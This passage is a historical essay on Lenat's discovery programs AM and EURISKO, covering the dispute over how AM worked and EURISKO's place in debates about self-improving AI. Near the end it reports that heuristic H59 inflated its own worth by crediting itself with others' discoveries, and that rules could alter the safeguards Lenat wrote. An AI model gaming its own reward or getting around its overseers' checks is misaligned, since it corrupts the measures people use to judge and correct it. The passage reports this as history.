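# What AM and EURISKO discovered: Ritchie and Hanna's criticism and Lenat's reply

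## What Ritchie and Hanna objected to, and how Lenat answered

AM was a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford University. It made new mathematical concepts and proposed conjectures about them by following rules of thumb. Lenat started it with simple ideas about sets and lists, and he reported that it went on to rediscover numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. AM stored each concept as a record with separate entries for such things as its definitions and examples. Lenat later wrote a successor, EURISKO, which could also change its own rules of thumb.

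In 1984, eight years after Lenat finished the thesis, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a twenty-page examination of AM by two British computer scientists, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example in arguing that researchers across the field built large, impressive-looking programs but did not always state clearly what theory the programs contained, which left others without a firm basis for further work. They granted that AM's performance was impressive but called its techniques "somewhat obscure". They did not examine its successor, EURISKO.

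AM suited the purpose because Lenat had made a definite claim about it. *AM* (Lenat 1976) describes a program that repeatedly takes the best-supported task from its agenda, a list of waiting jobs, and carries it out using about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat wrote that all of AM's activity "can be viewed as testing the underlying body of heuristic rules". On this view, the loop and the rules are the theory, and the rediscovery of numbers and primes is the evidence for it. So it matters a good deal whether AM ran the loop and rules that Lenat printed, because otherwise the results in the thesis came from a different program from the one it describes.

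Rowe and Partridge (1993), in *Creativity*, a survey of programs meant to be creative, understood the critics in roughly this way. On their reading, Ritchie and Hanna accepted that somebody could write a program to do what Lenat described, but argued that Lenat had not done so and that this "somewhat invalidates his claims". Derek Partridge knew Ritchie and Hanna's paper well, having co-edited the volume that reprinted it as Ritchie and Hanna (1990).

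Lenat answered twice. A first draft, dated October 1982, survives in the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, so he had the critics' text almost two years before it was printed. He wrote the published answer with John Seely Brown of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and it appeared in the same 1984 issue as the criticism. In the draft, he wrote that looking over his old code gave him shivers. He strongly agreed with the critics' moral and only wished they had dissected somebody else's program. He promised to settle most of their detailed questions and most of their larger ones, but said he would not address their plea for better standards of reporting.

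The published reply is more organised. Liu, in *Cyc*, a long essay on Lenat's career, quotes the passage in which Lenat and Brown sort the critics' difficulties into four kinds:

- The thesis never explained how AM computed notions such as "not very often", mostly because the code for them was trivial.
- Lenat had squeezed large pieces of code into brief English phrases, and exceptions fell out on the way.
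- The critics had misread some passages.
- The thesis really did contradict itself in a few places.

Only the charge of misreading puts the fault with the critics.

### The loop and the rules

Lenat had written of the loop that picks the top task and tries to carry it out, "This is the whole control structure!" A program's control structure is the part that decides what it does next. Ritchie and Hanna saw signs of something more complicated. In one example, reported by Rowe and Partridge, they asked whether the rules for judging how interesting a concept is were a separate body of rules with its own place in the program, or just rules for the ordinary task of filling in a concept's worth, the number that rated its promise. Some printed rules also opened with a condition like "After trying to...", which makes sense only if some part of the program records what AM has already tried.

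In his draft, Lenat insisted that the control structure was as he had reported it and that the complications lay in the rules, but the details he gave make the two harder to separate. The rules for suggesting new tasks were in one big list, and AM ran all of them whenever the priority of the top task dropped below a slowly varying threshold. For an ordinary task, AM gathered the relevant rules, ran them in order, and then ran them all again. It kept a detailed trace so that a rule could check whether any other rule had found something. Lenat agreed that the interest rules belonged under filling in worth, as the critics had supposed, and wished he had thought of it.

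The program is still a loop over an agenda, but a moving threshold, a second pass and a shared record of the first pass also help decide what it does next, so they are part of its control structure. Lenat's short description was accurate as an outline, but he was wrong to present it as complete. The critics are right on this point, though it is a minor one, since Lenat needed only a few lines of the draft to describe the missing pieces.

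The objection about merged rules is more serious. The thesis has an appendix of about fifty pages that lists the heuristics in English. The critics suspected that many of these were "lumped together" in the program in large pieces of Lisp, the language in which Lenat wrote AM. In his draft, Lenat called this a misunderstanding but largely confirmed it. Where three rules for finding examples of some concept worked together, he had often coded them as a single block and listed them as three in the appendix. AM's code therefore had about 150 rules, some of them very big, rather than 243. He added that AM and other work of the period, such as the medical program MYCIN, had since taught people why rules should be kept separate even in the code.

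Lenat had not hidden the translation. He warned in a draft of his chapter on heuristics that the appendix gives them condensed and in English, and he printed a few in Lisp in the thesis for comparison. The condensing is still a problem for the theory, because if one block of code implements three printed rules, nobody can remove one of the three and run AM again to see what it contributed. The order of steps inside the block is also a control decision that the English sentences do not show. Lenat did experiment with changing heuristics, but he could change only what was in the code, and a reader of the appendix could not easily tell how the printed rules corresponded to it.

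### What "not very often" leaves out

Many of the printed rules depend on a vague word. Rule 218 begins "If two expressions are structurally similar", and rule 129 has AM replace a value with a "very similar" one. The critics asked what counted as similar. Liu adds rule 75, which says a certain kind of conjecture is interesting if AM uses it frequently, and asks how often AM must use it and how much its interest should then rise.

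A heuristic that Lenat published in more detail in 1983, and that Liu reproduces, gives some idea of how much detail a phrase like this can stand for. In English, the rule is that if a predicate, meaning a true-or-false test, is rarely true, AM should create generalizations of it. In the fuller version, "rarely" means less than 5 percent of the figure for an average predicate. The rule applies only if AM has at least ten seconds of processor time and 300 cells of memory to spare. When it fires, it lowers the predicate's worth by 10 percent, halves the worth of its special cases and raises the worth of its generalizations by 20 percent. The entry is dated June 1978, so it is not the version in the thesis, where Lenat gives a similar rule with a different threshold, ten failures for every success. Still, somebody who had only the English sentence would have to invent half a dozen numbers. The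 rule matters to AM's results, because when AM found very few examples of equal sets, it generalized the test for equality and arrived at "has the same length as", the first step towards its numbers.

Lenat and Brown first answered that the thesis passed over such things because their code was quite trivial. Later in the same article, in a passage Liu also quotes, they took most of this back. They said they had not realized until writing the paper that primitives such as Similar-To, Not-Often and Notice-Regularity, along with scores of others, "do themselves embody a large amount of heuristic knowledge". They added that in writing trivial but adequate Lisp versions of very subtle notions, they had exploited the structure of elementary mathematics or, in other words, "partially encoded" it.

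This is the largest concession in the exchange, and it weakens the first answer. Similarity between ideas is a very hard notion for a program to handle. If a few lines of Lisp were enough, that was because the ideas were elementary mathematics in a convenient form, and whoever wrote the code had fitted it to them, knowingly or not. The short code therefore contained some of AM's mathematical knowledge, which the appendix of English rules leaves out. But the concession does not establish that the primitives produced most of AM's results, since every program relies on primitives and neither side had measured how much these contributed. Lenat and Brown conceded that the heuristics presented in the thesis could not be cleanly separated from the code it treated as mere machinery and did not show.

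There is a concrete case of the same gap. Ken Haase of MIT, who rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO for a discovery program of his own, looked closely at an AM operation called Canonize. As Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, quotes it, Lenat's description is thoroughly general. Canonize takes two predicates, p1 and p2, where p1 is the looser, and builds a function f such that

p1(x, y) holds exactly when p2(f(x), f(y)) holds.

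If p1 is "same size" and p2 is "equal", then f can replace every element of a list with the same token, T, so any list of five things becomes five Ts. Lenat named these strings of Ts "Numbers", and AM then began working on arithmetic.

According to Haase, the code was far narrower than its printed description. It could recognise only a handful of ways of grouping lists, all fixed from the start and tied to simple edits such as reordering, adding or deleting elements. AM used it only once, to get from lists to numbers. Haase raised this to explain why AM stalled, not to accuse anyone. But the mismatch between code and description is a good example of what worried the critics, because it affected one of the most celebrated steps in AM's run.

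### "Hacks", and a charge the critics did not make

In his thesis, Lenat used the word "hack" for some of the code inside his rules and did not explain that code. Rowe and Partridge report the objection that many rules contain "special purpose hacks" and that some of AM's most interesting results depend crucially on those rules.

In the draft reply, Lenat called "hack" an unfortunate choice of word. He wrote that he had meant a piece of knowledge about generating programs in Interlisp, the dialect he was using, and nothing specific to mathematics or to AM's behaviour. But he agreed that the obscure passages were at the heart of why and how AM worked. He had begun AM as a thesis on automatic programming, under Cordell Green, and a fundamental source of its power was that it put together tiny Lisp programs and tried them out. He referred readers to papers he had written in 1975 for an explanation.

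This is a reasonable reply if the worry was that Lenat had hidden the answers in the program, but it is closer to an admission if the worry was that the thesis did not explain what made AM work. Lenat agrees that he left out the vital part, and the explanation he offers is in papers older than the thesis.

Rowe and Partridge went further and wrote that one could easily conjecture that Lenat wrote the hacks specifically to make these rediscoveries. Their only evidence is that the results depended on undescribed code. Later summaries of the 1984 paper credit Ritchie and Hanna with suspecting that much of the real work of discovery happened in procedures Lenat had not explained. In his draft, Lenat partly concedes this point, which concerns where in the program the work happened rather than whether he rigged the outcome.

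Lenat's experiments are some evidence against the stronger charge, that he planted AM's results. He reported that AM "withstood many kinds" of deliberate de-tuning, and that when he gave it a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, it was almost as productive there as in its original domain. A program built to find primes should not be able to do that. The experiments are not conclusive, because they come from the same thesis whose description of the program is in dispute. The narrowness of Canonize and the admission that the primitives partly encoded elementary mathematics support the charge. Lenat probably fitted AM to its subject without quite noticing. That would clear him of planting results, but it would not support the claim that the printed heuristics account for them.

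The critics also worried about the user's influence on AM's search. Naming one of AM's concepts raised its worth, and rule 2 raised the priority of any task involving something the user had recently mentioned. A user who recognised the primes and said so was therefore steering the search, and Rowe and Partridge compare this role to a teacher's. Lenat had been open about this, since he listed rule 2 himself and his thesis has a section on how the user and program interacted. But describing the mechanism does not show how far AM would have got without the user's input, and only that progress can be credited to the heuristics.

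### A program that kept changing

Some of the contradictions that the critics found concerned where AM stored its rules. Lenat had written that AM kept each rule in a subfacet, a compartment inside the facet, or entry, to which the rule applied, but other parts of the thesis seemed to contradict this. Lenat and Brown admitted that the thesis was, "annoyingly", genuinely inconsistent about whether facets had subfacets. They explained that AM changed in small ways every day while Lenat was writing, and that the Interlisp of 1975 kept running out of space, so he repeatedly altered the representation to free a few hundred cells of memory. In one case described in the draft, the rules for suggesting tasks began as subfacets, became facets and ended up in a list of their own.

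In the draft, Lenat replied that the critics had worked out the right answer to each of these questions, so the thesis could not have been *too* sloppy. This seems fair for misplaced headings and similar errors, which a careful reader could correct. Ritchie and Hanna had done so, although they could not know that their guesses were right until Lenat confirmed them.

The defence does not address which program the thesis describes. If the arrangement of rules changed from month to month, then "AM" names a series of programs, and the thesis draws on more than one of them. The changes may all have been cosmetic, as Lenat and Brown imply when they attribute them to lack of memory, but a reader of the thesis had no way to check.

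Ritchie and Hanna also criticized how AM's concepts were organized. They found the concept "non-concept" especially confusing. It was supposed to hold information about things that are not concepts. AM also used two kinds of link that were easy to mix up, one for "is a special case of" and another for "is an example of". Squaring is a special case of multiplication, yet both are examples of a numeric function, which is in turn a special case of an operation. This criticism concerns AM's design rather than how it was reported, and more memory would not have fixed the problem.

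### Whether anyone could check it

Most of these disputes would have been short if the critics had had the program. The thesis did not include the full program, only a little of the Lisp and some fifty pages of traces, one of which Lenat called "unadulterated". Lenat and Brown conceded this point completely in their published reply, where Liu quotes them as saying that "the code ought to have been provided". Lenat still never published it, and it came to light only after his death.

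Liu concludes that the thesis is not detailed enough for anyone to rebuild AM from it. That may be a little strong. Haase wrote that the first version of his program, Cyrano, followed Lenat's descriptions of AM and EURISKO almost directly, so the descriptions were good enough to produce a relative of AM, though not to test AM itself. If a rebuilt version fails to find the primes, the theory may be wrong, or the builder may have written a different Similar-To. If it succeeds, the builder's own primitives, shaped by knowing where the search ought to lead, may be responsible. Without the original code, one can't tell these cases apart, so a copy proves rather little either way.

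Three years after the exchange, Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, complained to a mailing list that nobody yet understood why AM had worked. In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) considered AM a success for AI because it showed interesting and novel behaviour, but a "methodological failure" because no one had run the follow-up studies that would have found the cause. Ritchie and Hanna held that Lenat had not said clearly what he built, whereas Dietterich faulted the field for not experimenting on it afterwards. But outsiders could hardly run those experiments without the program, and Lenat, who had it, had moved on to EURISKO.

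### Ritchie's second look

Ritchie returned to the case at a conference on AI and mathematics in Glasgow in April 1991, when he could draw on fifteen years of history as well as the close reading of 1984. In *Learning from am* (Ritchie 1991), he observed that AM had seemed to be spectacular progress, but that very little later work had built on it apart from Lenat's own EURISKO. He asked why AM's performance had looked so astonishing and why it had been so hard to replicate or extend. As in 1984, he used the answers to draw lessons about method in AI generally.

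The shortage of successors fits the critics' claim that obscure programs make poor foundations, but it has another possible explanation. AM may have offered less to build on than the early reports suggested. It ran out of promising tasks soon after its best results, and according to Haase's analysis, the operation that gave it numbers could do nothing with its own output. A fully documented AM might have been just as much of a dead end, but researchers could have found that out by experiment in a year or two.

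## Why AM worked: Lenat and Brown's explanation and its rivals

Besides its admissions, the published reply contained a new theory of why AM had worked. In his thesis, Lenat had credited the heuristics, but by 1983 he thought much of the credit belonged to Lisp. Lenat and Brown (1983) presented the theory in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a five-page paper at the AAAI conference, a large American meeting on AI. Their reply to Ritchie and Hanna, a longer article with the same title, followed in 1984.

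By Lenat's account, the theory came out of a failure. AM had stopped making discoveries because it could not find new heuristics for the subjects it opened up, and he assumed he could fix this by letting it study heuristics as it had studied sets. This was much harder than he expected. Lenat argued in *EURISKO* (1983) that the difficulty arose because AM was really an automatic programming system. It held each mathematical concept as a piece of Lisp that could recognize examples of the concept, and it made new concepts by modifying and combining these pieces. John McCarthy had designed Lisp with close ties to the foundations of mathematics, so simple changes to the code for a useful mathematical idea often gave another useful one.

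### One deleted line

The best example is the step that led AM to numbers. AM started with a test for whether two lists are equal. In simplified Lisp, such a test looks like this:

```lisp
(DEFUN LIST-EQUAL (x y)
  (COND ((OR (ATOM x) (ATOM y)) (EQ x y))
        (T (AND (LIST-EQUAL (CAR x) (CAR y))
                (LIST-EQUAL (CDR x) (CDR y))))))
```

CAR means the first element of a list, and CDR means everything after it. ATOM is true of anything that has no parts, including the empty list. So if either list is empty, the function checks whether the other is empty too. Otherwise it compares the first elements and then the rest, and both comparisons must succeed.

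Now delete the line that compares the first elements, and rename the function:

```lisp
(DEFUN SAME-SIZE (x y)
  (COND ((OR (ATOM x) (ATOM y)) (EQ x y))
        (T (SAME-SIZE (CDR x) (CDR y)))))
```

This version steps along both lists without comparing their elements, and it returns true only if the lists end together. The lists (a b c) and (d e f) fail the original test and pass the new one. The result is a test for equal length, although nothing in the edit refers to length or counting.

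Deleting the other comparison gives a test for whether two lists begin with the same element. Both tests appear in *Results* (1976), the thesis chapter in which Lenat lists the tasks of what was perhaps AM's best run. When AM generalized Equal, it produced "Same-size", "Equal-CARs" and, in his words, "some losers". Edits like these can easily produce losers. For example, changing AND to OR in the original gives a test that two simple lists pass if they have the same length or agree in any one position, and it is hard to think of a use for that. But if even a third of such edits give an idea that mathematicians already care about, a program can make a lot of progress by trying them.

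Other operations produced a similar mix of useful and useless concepts. Coalesce, for example, makes a function of two arguments into a function of one by using the same argument twice. It turned addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. It also turned set membership into a test that was never true, and set union into a function that returned whatever set it received.

Lenat had opened his account of the run with a passage by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought nearly all combinations of known ideas are useless and the inventor's real work is choosing among them. If the 1983 theory is right that Lisp makes a decent share of the combinations useful, Poincaré's view applies less well to AM. The program had less choosing to do, and the heuristics that did the choosing deserve less credit.

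### Why the same edits ruined heuristics

AM's heuristics were also written in Lisp, so Lenat could apply the same operations to them. He reports that the new heuristics were almost always useless and often "worse than useless". This was partly because heuristics were long. The test for equality is a few lines long, and each comparison in it is a mathematical idea. A heuristic was a large piece of code, much of it housekeeping, and deleting a random part would usually leave something that crashed or did nothing sensible. Lisp also wasn't designed so that its small parts would correspond to the parts of a heuristic.

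Lenat's remedy in EURISKO was a language in which a heuristic's form did correspond to its meaning. Each heuristic was divided into dozens of slots, or named entries, instead of being written as one block of code. One slot held a quick test of whether the rule might apply (IfPotentiallyRelevant), and another held a slower, more careful test (IfTrulyRelevant). Others set out how much time or memory the rule needed, what it should print and what it should conjecture. One rule, for example, says to generalize a predicate that is rarely true. A mutation that changes only the time limit gives the same advice with a different budget. A mutation that changes only the action might give a rule that drops the predicate instead. Either mutated rule could be bad, but it would still make sense as a rule.

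Lenat also separated meanings that a looser notation runs together. "Size(Ships) = Large" might mean that each ship is large, that there are many ships, or that EURISKO's entry on ships takes up a lot of memory, so he recorded each meaning separately. Similarly, a concept had one number for its value in its subject and another for its usefulness to EURISKO as a data structure. A program that changes rules without understanding them needs this separation because it can't use context to work out which meaning their author intended.

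According to Lenat, changes to the new rules usually made sense. He reports that EURISKO began with about 200 mathematical concepts and, in some 500 hours of running, considered another thousand, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, and seven were useful new types of slot. One of the heuristics was that if you are going to use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. EURISKO had found that multiplying is quick while finding every factorization of a number is slow. But Lenat adds, "sadly", that it devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked.

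This gives the theory some support, because mutation of heuristics went from nearly hopeless to occasionally productive after Lenat changed the representation. But he didn't test that change on its own. He had also replaced most of AM's 243 rules with fifty more general ones, rebuilt the control structure and given the program a separate agenda for each topic. And he says the new language took shape "partly by design and partly by evolution", so he was adjusting it as he saw how EURISKO performed.

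### Where the meaning resides

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown say that their findings raise the question of "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts that AI programs discover. AM's numbers, for example, were bags (unordered collections) of Ts. Haase points out that AM never formed the idea of all collections with five members. It had only a particular token, which represented them mainly to the user who named it.

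That is true of the name, but the arithmetic did not depend on it. If you combine a bag of two Ts with a bag of three, you get five Ts whatever anyone calls them, so the operation AM derived behaves like addition. Part of the meaning was therefore in the program, as structure that matched arithmetic. Another part came from Lisp, which made that structure easy to reach, and Lenat supplied the rest by recognizing it.

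The theory therefore moves some of the credit from AM to McCarthy and Lenat, who designed a space of definitions worth searching. AM may still deserve credit for finding its way through that space, but that depends on how much guidance the search needed, which Lenat and Brown's theory doesn't settle. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI systems, goes further and treats much of AM's apparent fertility as an artifact of an encoding in which random mutations happened to match meaningful objects. "Random" seems too strong, since a heuristic led AM to generalize Equal when it did.

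Lenat himself had considered a less flattering explanation. In his EURISKO article he grants that each of AM's heuristics, however general it looked, might have been "merely an encoding" of known mathematics, although he strongly believed that it was not. He saw EURISKO as a good test, because rules that only encoded mathematics should be of little help in other fields. EURISKO won two war-game tournaments, so its general method was not confined to mathematics. But it used different rules in a different language, so we can't tell from those wins whether AM's heuristics encoded known mathematics, and the later concession about AM's primitives counts against Lenat's belief that they did not.

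### The rival explanations

In 1987 Lenat changed his emphasis again. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, he and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford argued that the ultimate limit on AM and EURISKO was their lack of the everyday knowledge that people share, rather than computing time or the need to learn new representations. Dietterich quotes their claim that such programs need "a massive fraction of consensus reality" in the machine beforehand. This was also the premise of Cyc, Lenat's next project.

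This is an explanation of why the programs stopped, not why they had worked. AM reached the primes with no knowledge of everyday life, and number theory doesn't seem to need any. There is slightly better evidence for the narrower claim that AM lacked mathematical knowledge. In the 1976 run, the user had to give AM efficient methods for finding square roots, factorizations and divisors. But neither author had tested whether more knowledge would have kept AM going.

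Dietterich thought that all three of Lenat's explanations were untested, and he offered his own. On his hypothesis, AM succeeded because its operations for creating concepts generated a space "dense in interesting mathematical concepts". He drew three predictions from this:

- Heuristics hardly matter. A brute-force search with the same operations would cost more, but only polynomially more and not exponentially.
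- Lisp hardly matters. Any other representation would do as well, because AM very rarely used mutation.
- Knowledge of the world is irrelevant, since AM succeeded without it.

He was already running an experiment on the hypothesis, but he gave no results.

Dietterich's remark about mutation appears to contradict Lenat and Brown directly, partly because they use the word differently. Lenat's list of Lisp mutations includes composing two functions and removing an argument. AM could do both without examining the code inside the functions. For example, it could square a number by calling multiplication with that number as both arguments. Dietterich seems to have meant only changes to the code inside a definition.

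In that narrower sense of mutation, the 1976 task list mostly supports Dietterich's claim that AM seldom used it. Nearly everything AM made after numbers came from restricting, composing, inverting or repeating functions it already had. But he appears to be wrong to infer that the representation was unimportant. AM reached arithmetic through Same-size, the clearest case of an edited definition, because Canonize needed both Equal and Same-size to produce numbers.

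The same list is good evidence for density. AM arrived at multiplication by three routes in a single run. One was to replace every T in the first number with a copy of the second number and pool the results, so that three Ts and two Ts give six. Another was repeated addition. When a program keeps reaching the same good idea, good ideas are probably close together in the region it is searching. *Discovery Systems* (Haase 1986), an earlier memo on Cyrano, reports that multiplication was one syntactic step from AM's starting point and the operation that finds a number's divisors was five. Haase concludes that an exhaustive search would eventually have found both.

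"Eventually" matters here because the number of combinations grows explosively as the program goes deeper. With a hundred concepts and one operation that combines any two, there are 10,000 ordered pairs to try. If the program then combines the results with each other, there are 100 million. At any fixed depth, the growth is still polynomial in the number of starting concepts, as Dietterich predicted. Brute force can plausibly replace the heuristics for multiplication, but probably not for ideas many steps further on.

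The best experiment was by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University. Dietterich reports that Shen devised a set of operators and applied them by brute force, without editing the internal form of the starting concepts. The operators produced addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, doubling, halving, squares, square roots, exponentiation, iterated exponentiation and logarithms. This result is a serious problem for the view that AM needed either its heuristics or its editable Lisp to reach these operations.

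This explanation leaves open how AM got to numbers. Dietterich's list of what Shen's operators found does not include numbers, primes or Goldbach's conjecture. Shen also devised his own operators rather than using AM's, and he did so after AM's discoveries were known. If well-chosen operators are enough, the mathematical knowledge may be in the operators rather than the representation, but a person chose the operators too.

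Haase accepted Lenat and Brown's account but thought it incomplete. In his view, AM's achievement was defining numbers and primes, and marking primes as interesting, rather than finding multiplication and divisors. AM could use each new concept to define the next ones. Haase called this a cycle, which continues only if a program can use its own output as input. The rule that forms the overlap of two classes meets this condition because an overlap is itself a class, so the rule can be applied to it again.

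Canonize fails here because it relied on differences between lists, and bags of identical Ts have almost nothing left to vary. Haase's replacement for Canonize in Cyrano would produce the class of all five-element lists instead of a token. He expected it to find things like modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, but it had not yet done so in 1987. His analysis gives a specific mechanical reason for at least one of AM's dead ends, which the appeal to common sense does not. But he had rebuilt only part of AM, and he had not shown that repairing Canonize would have let the original program continue making discoveries.

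Haase also describes how AM reached the primes and Goldbach's conjecture differently from the task list. In his account, AM finds that some factorizations are pairs, whereas in the list it collects the numbers with exactly two divisors. AM may have taken different routes in different runs, but we would need the program itself to find out.

### The program turns up

While rereading Lenat's thesis in November 2023, a programmer who goes by White_Flame noticed that Lenat named AM's files and told readers they could "steal" the program by copying them. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes searching for those names and finding Lenat's old directories in SAILDART, the archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's files. The directories, which were password-protected until Lenat's death, contained AM, EURISKO and material for the war game.

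EURISKO now runs in Medley, a revival of the Interlisp system for modern computers. A user called seveno4 got it working "with almost no changes" to the code, and seveno4's *EURISKO* explains how to compile and start the program. The files date from Lenat's years at Stanford, but he ran much of the war-game work on Xerox machines, so the recovered version may not be the one that won the tournaments.

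AM's surviving files are less convenient to work with because they come from different versions of the program. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that CON6, one of the main files, is much newer than the others and that Lenat had at some point split another in two. Such a mixture is to be expected, since Lenat changed the program every day. Paper copies could help to sort out the versions. Stanford holds a December 1975 printout, Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp*, and the Computer History Museum has a 1975 listing of CON6 and a 1976 listing of TOP6, the file he later split. Bruce Porter's group at the University of Texas at Austin has also rewritten AM in Prolog, as *am-utexas*, but a rewrite can't show what Lenat's code did.

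As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a run of the recovered AM, a systematic comparison of its code with the thesis, or an ablation. AM's age does little to explain this, since even older programs have been revived. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) reports reviving two versions of the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program from 1956, and *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026) covers similar work on programs from 1961 and 1984. Lenat tried removing concepts and altering heuristics in 1976, but none of the experiments listed in his results chapter concerned the way AM wrote its concepts down.

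Two experiments would do much to decide between Lenat and Brown's explanation and Dietterich's. One is to keep AM's operations for making concepts but choose its tasks at random. If Dietterich is right, AM should still reach the primes, only more slowly. The other is to let AM call its Lisp definitions but not read or edit them. Lenat and Brown's theory predicts that AM would then find far less, and Dietterich's that it would find almost as much. Judging by the 1976 run, AM would probably stall just before numbers, but would then find most of arithmetic if someone gave it the concept Same-size.

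## EURISKO in arguments about self-improving AI

AM could revise its mathematical concepts but not the heuristics it used to find them. EURISKO could revise both, which is why people who argue about self-improving AI still bring it up. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this argument, calls EURISKO "one of the first recursively self-improving systems". "Recursively" means the program's improvements can include better ways of improving itself.

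In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) describes the cycle behind AM: collect data about a new concept, look for patterns, test conjectures, and define further concepts that make the best conjectures shorter to state. For EURISKO he added two steps, also guided by heuristics. The program should occasionally form new heuristics from hindsight and, more rarely, change its representation. Each heuristic was a concept like any other, so one heuristic could examine and alter another.

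### How EURISKO changed its own rules

Lenat describes one such change in detail. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so EURISKO applied another heuristic, which was to generalize anything that often succeeds. H12 began with a quick test of whether it might be relevant, and the test's conditions were joined by AND. EURISKO changed the AND to OR. The new version passed the test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It followed the new heuristics only some of the time, recorded how well they worked, and eventually kept two, including one that forbids changing AND to OR in a heuristic's conditions.

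This is real self-improvement on a small scale, since a failed change taught the program not to make that kind of change again. EURISKO did worse at changing its own code. It learned to replace EQUAL, Lisp's thorough test for equality, with the faster and stricter EQ, which occasionally helped but mostly produced "downright bugs". Lenat had also written the control structure, the loop that ran EURISKO's rules of thumb, as a set of concepts so that the program could modify it as it modified the rules, but he reports that this always produced bugs.

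H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, quickly reached a worth of nearly 999, the maximum. Lenat could not see why until he watched it run and found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. A rule that happened to raise its own worth would do well whatever else it did, so this required no intent. Lenat found such tricks hard to stop because the rules could alter any safeguard he wrote. He finally put a small part of the code where the rules could not change it. Another heuristic stated that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, but fortunately it was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

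### The fleets and the circuits

EURISKO is known mostly for playing a war game, *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The game's rules ran to over a hundred pages. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, damage and so on, and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then ran simulated battles. After each one, it listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several rules that would each explain the result. It checked these rules against earlier battles and designed new fleets to decide between those that still fit.

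Changes to the fleets were random at first, but rules such as "more armour" soon guided them. Large numbers of small missiles replaced enormous guns. The fleet that Lenat took to the American national tournament in July 1981 had 96 ships, 75 of them of one slow, heavily armoured type. Most rivals brought about twenty ships, each with a huge gun. In a typical battle, the rival's ships sank about fifteen of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost five of their own. That left the rival with 15 ships and EURISKO with 81. After the next exchange they had 11 and 70, and two exchanges later they had 1 and 46.

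EURISKO found one of its oddest ships by accident. In a simulation, a lifeboat was the only survivor of a bad fleet, and nothing could hit it. The tournament fleet therefore included a tiny, agile ship that could stay in the battle alone while the others withdrew for repairs. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

The organizers banned such repairs for 1982, and Lenat won again with a fleet made up mostly of fast, unarmoured ships. EURISKO had kept a heuristic from the year before that favoured nearly extreme solutions in almost every decision about fleets. It used this to design a ship with practically no defence, which helped decide the final. The second win is better evidence of learning than the first, because a heuristic EURISKO had worked out under one set of rules was useful under another. According to the LessWrong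 wiki, the organizers then threatened to cancel the tournament if Lenat came back. Lenat doesn't mention this in his own article, which he revised in October 1982, and he looks forward there to competing in 1983.

Lenat credited the win 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he caught mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of its time. He reviewed its work after every twelve hours or so of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. EURISKO used 1,300 hours of processor time on the game, so he must have done this about a hundred times.

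The 60/40 split is a guess, since Lenat reports no run in which EURISKO worked without his help. He also says that a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so another player had come close to the same idea. The discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

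In circuit design, EURISKO began by combining regions of treated silicon, metal and electric fields, and it quickly reinvented the MOSFET, a standard transistor. Lenat explained this as he had explained AM's results, by saying that such devices were short expressions in the language he had supplied. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer who was helping him, thought this level of detail too low, so they moved to designing paths for current and left Gibbons to find ways to build the results. Heuristics about symmetry then led to a compact device that computes two logical functions at once, which Lenat wanted to use as a building block for three-dimensional chips. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, a far lower rate than AM's in arithmetic. This makes the circuits better evidence for the value of heuristics.

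It is less clear when EURISKO stopped improving. Lenat's 1983 article describes only local failures. EURISKO was missing heuristics for mathematics, and it eventually ran out of things to try in *Traveller*. Lenat was otherwise optimistic and planned to concentrate on chips. The idea that the whole program had reached its limit came later, including from Lenat himself in 1987. Nobody seems to have published a count of new heuristics against running time, so we can't tell whether EURISKO stopped finding them suddenly or gradually.

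### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky thought one probably would at some point, and called this "FOOM". He had to explain why EURISKO had not done this, because he thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

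Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares ordinary progress to a bond whose owner spends the interest. The total paid out, y, grows in a straight line, as y = mt. If the owner reinvests the interest, the rate of growth depends on y itself:

dy/dt = my,

and y grows exponentially. An AI that redesigns itself would be reinvesting in this sense.

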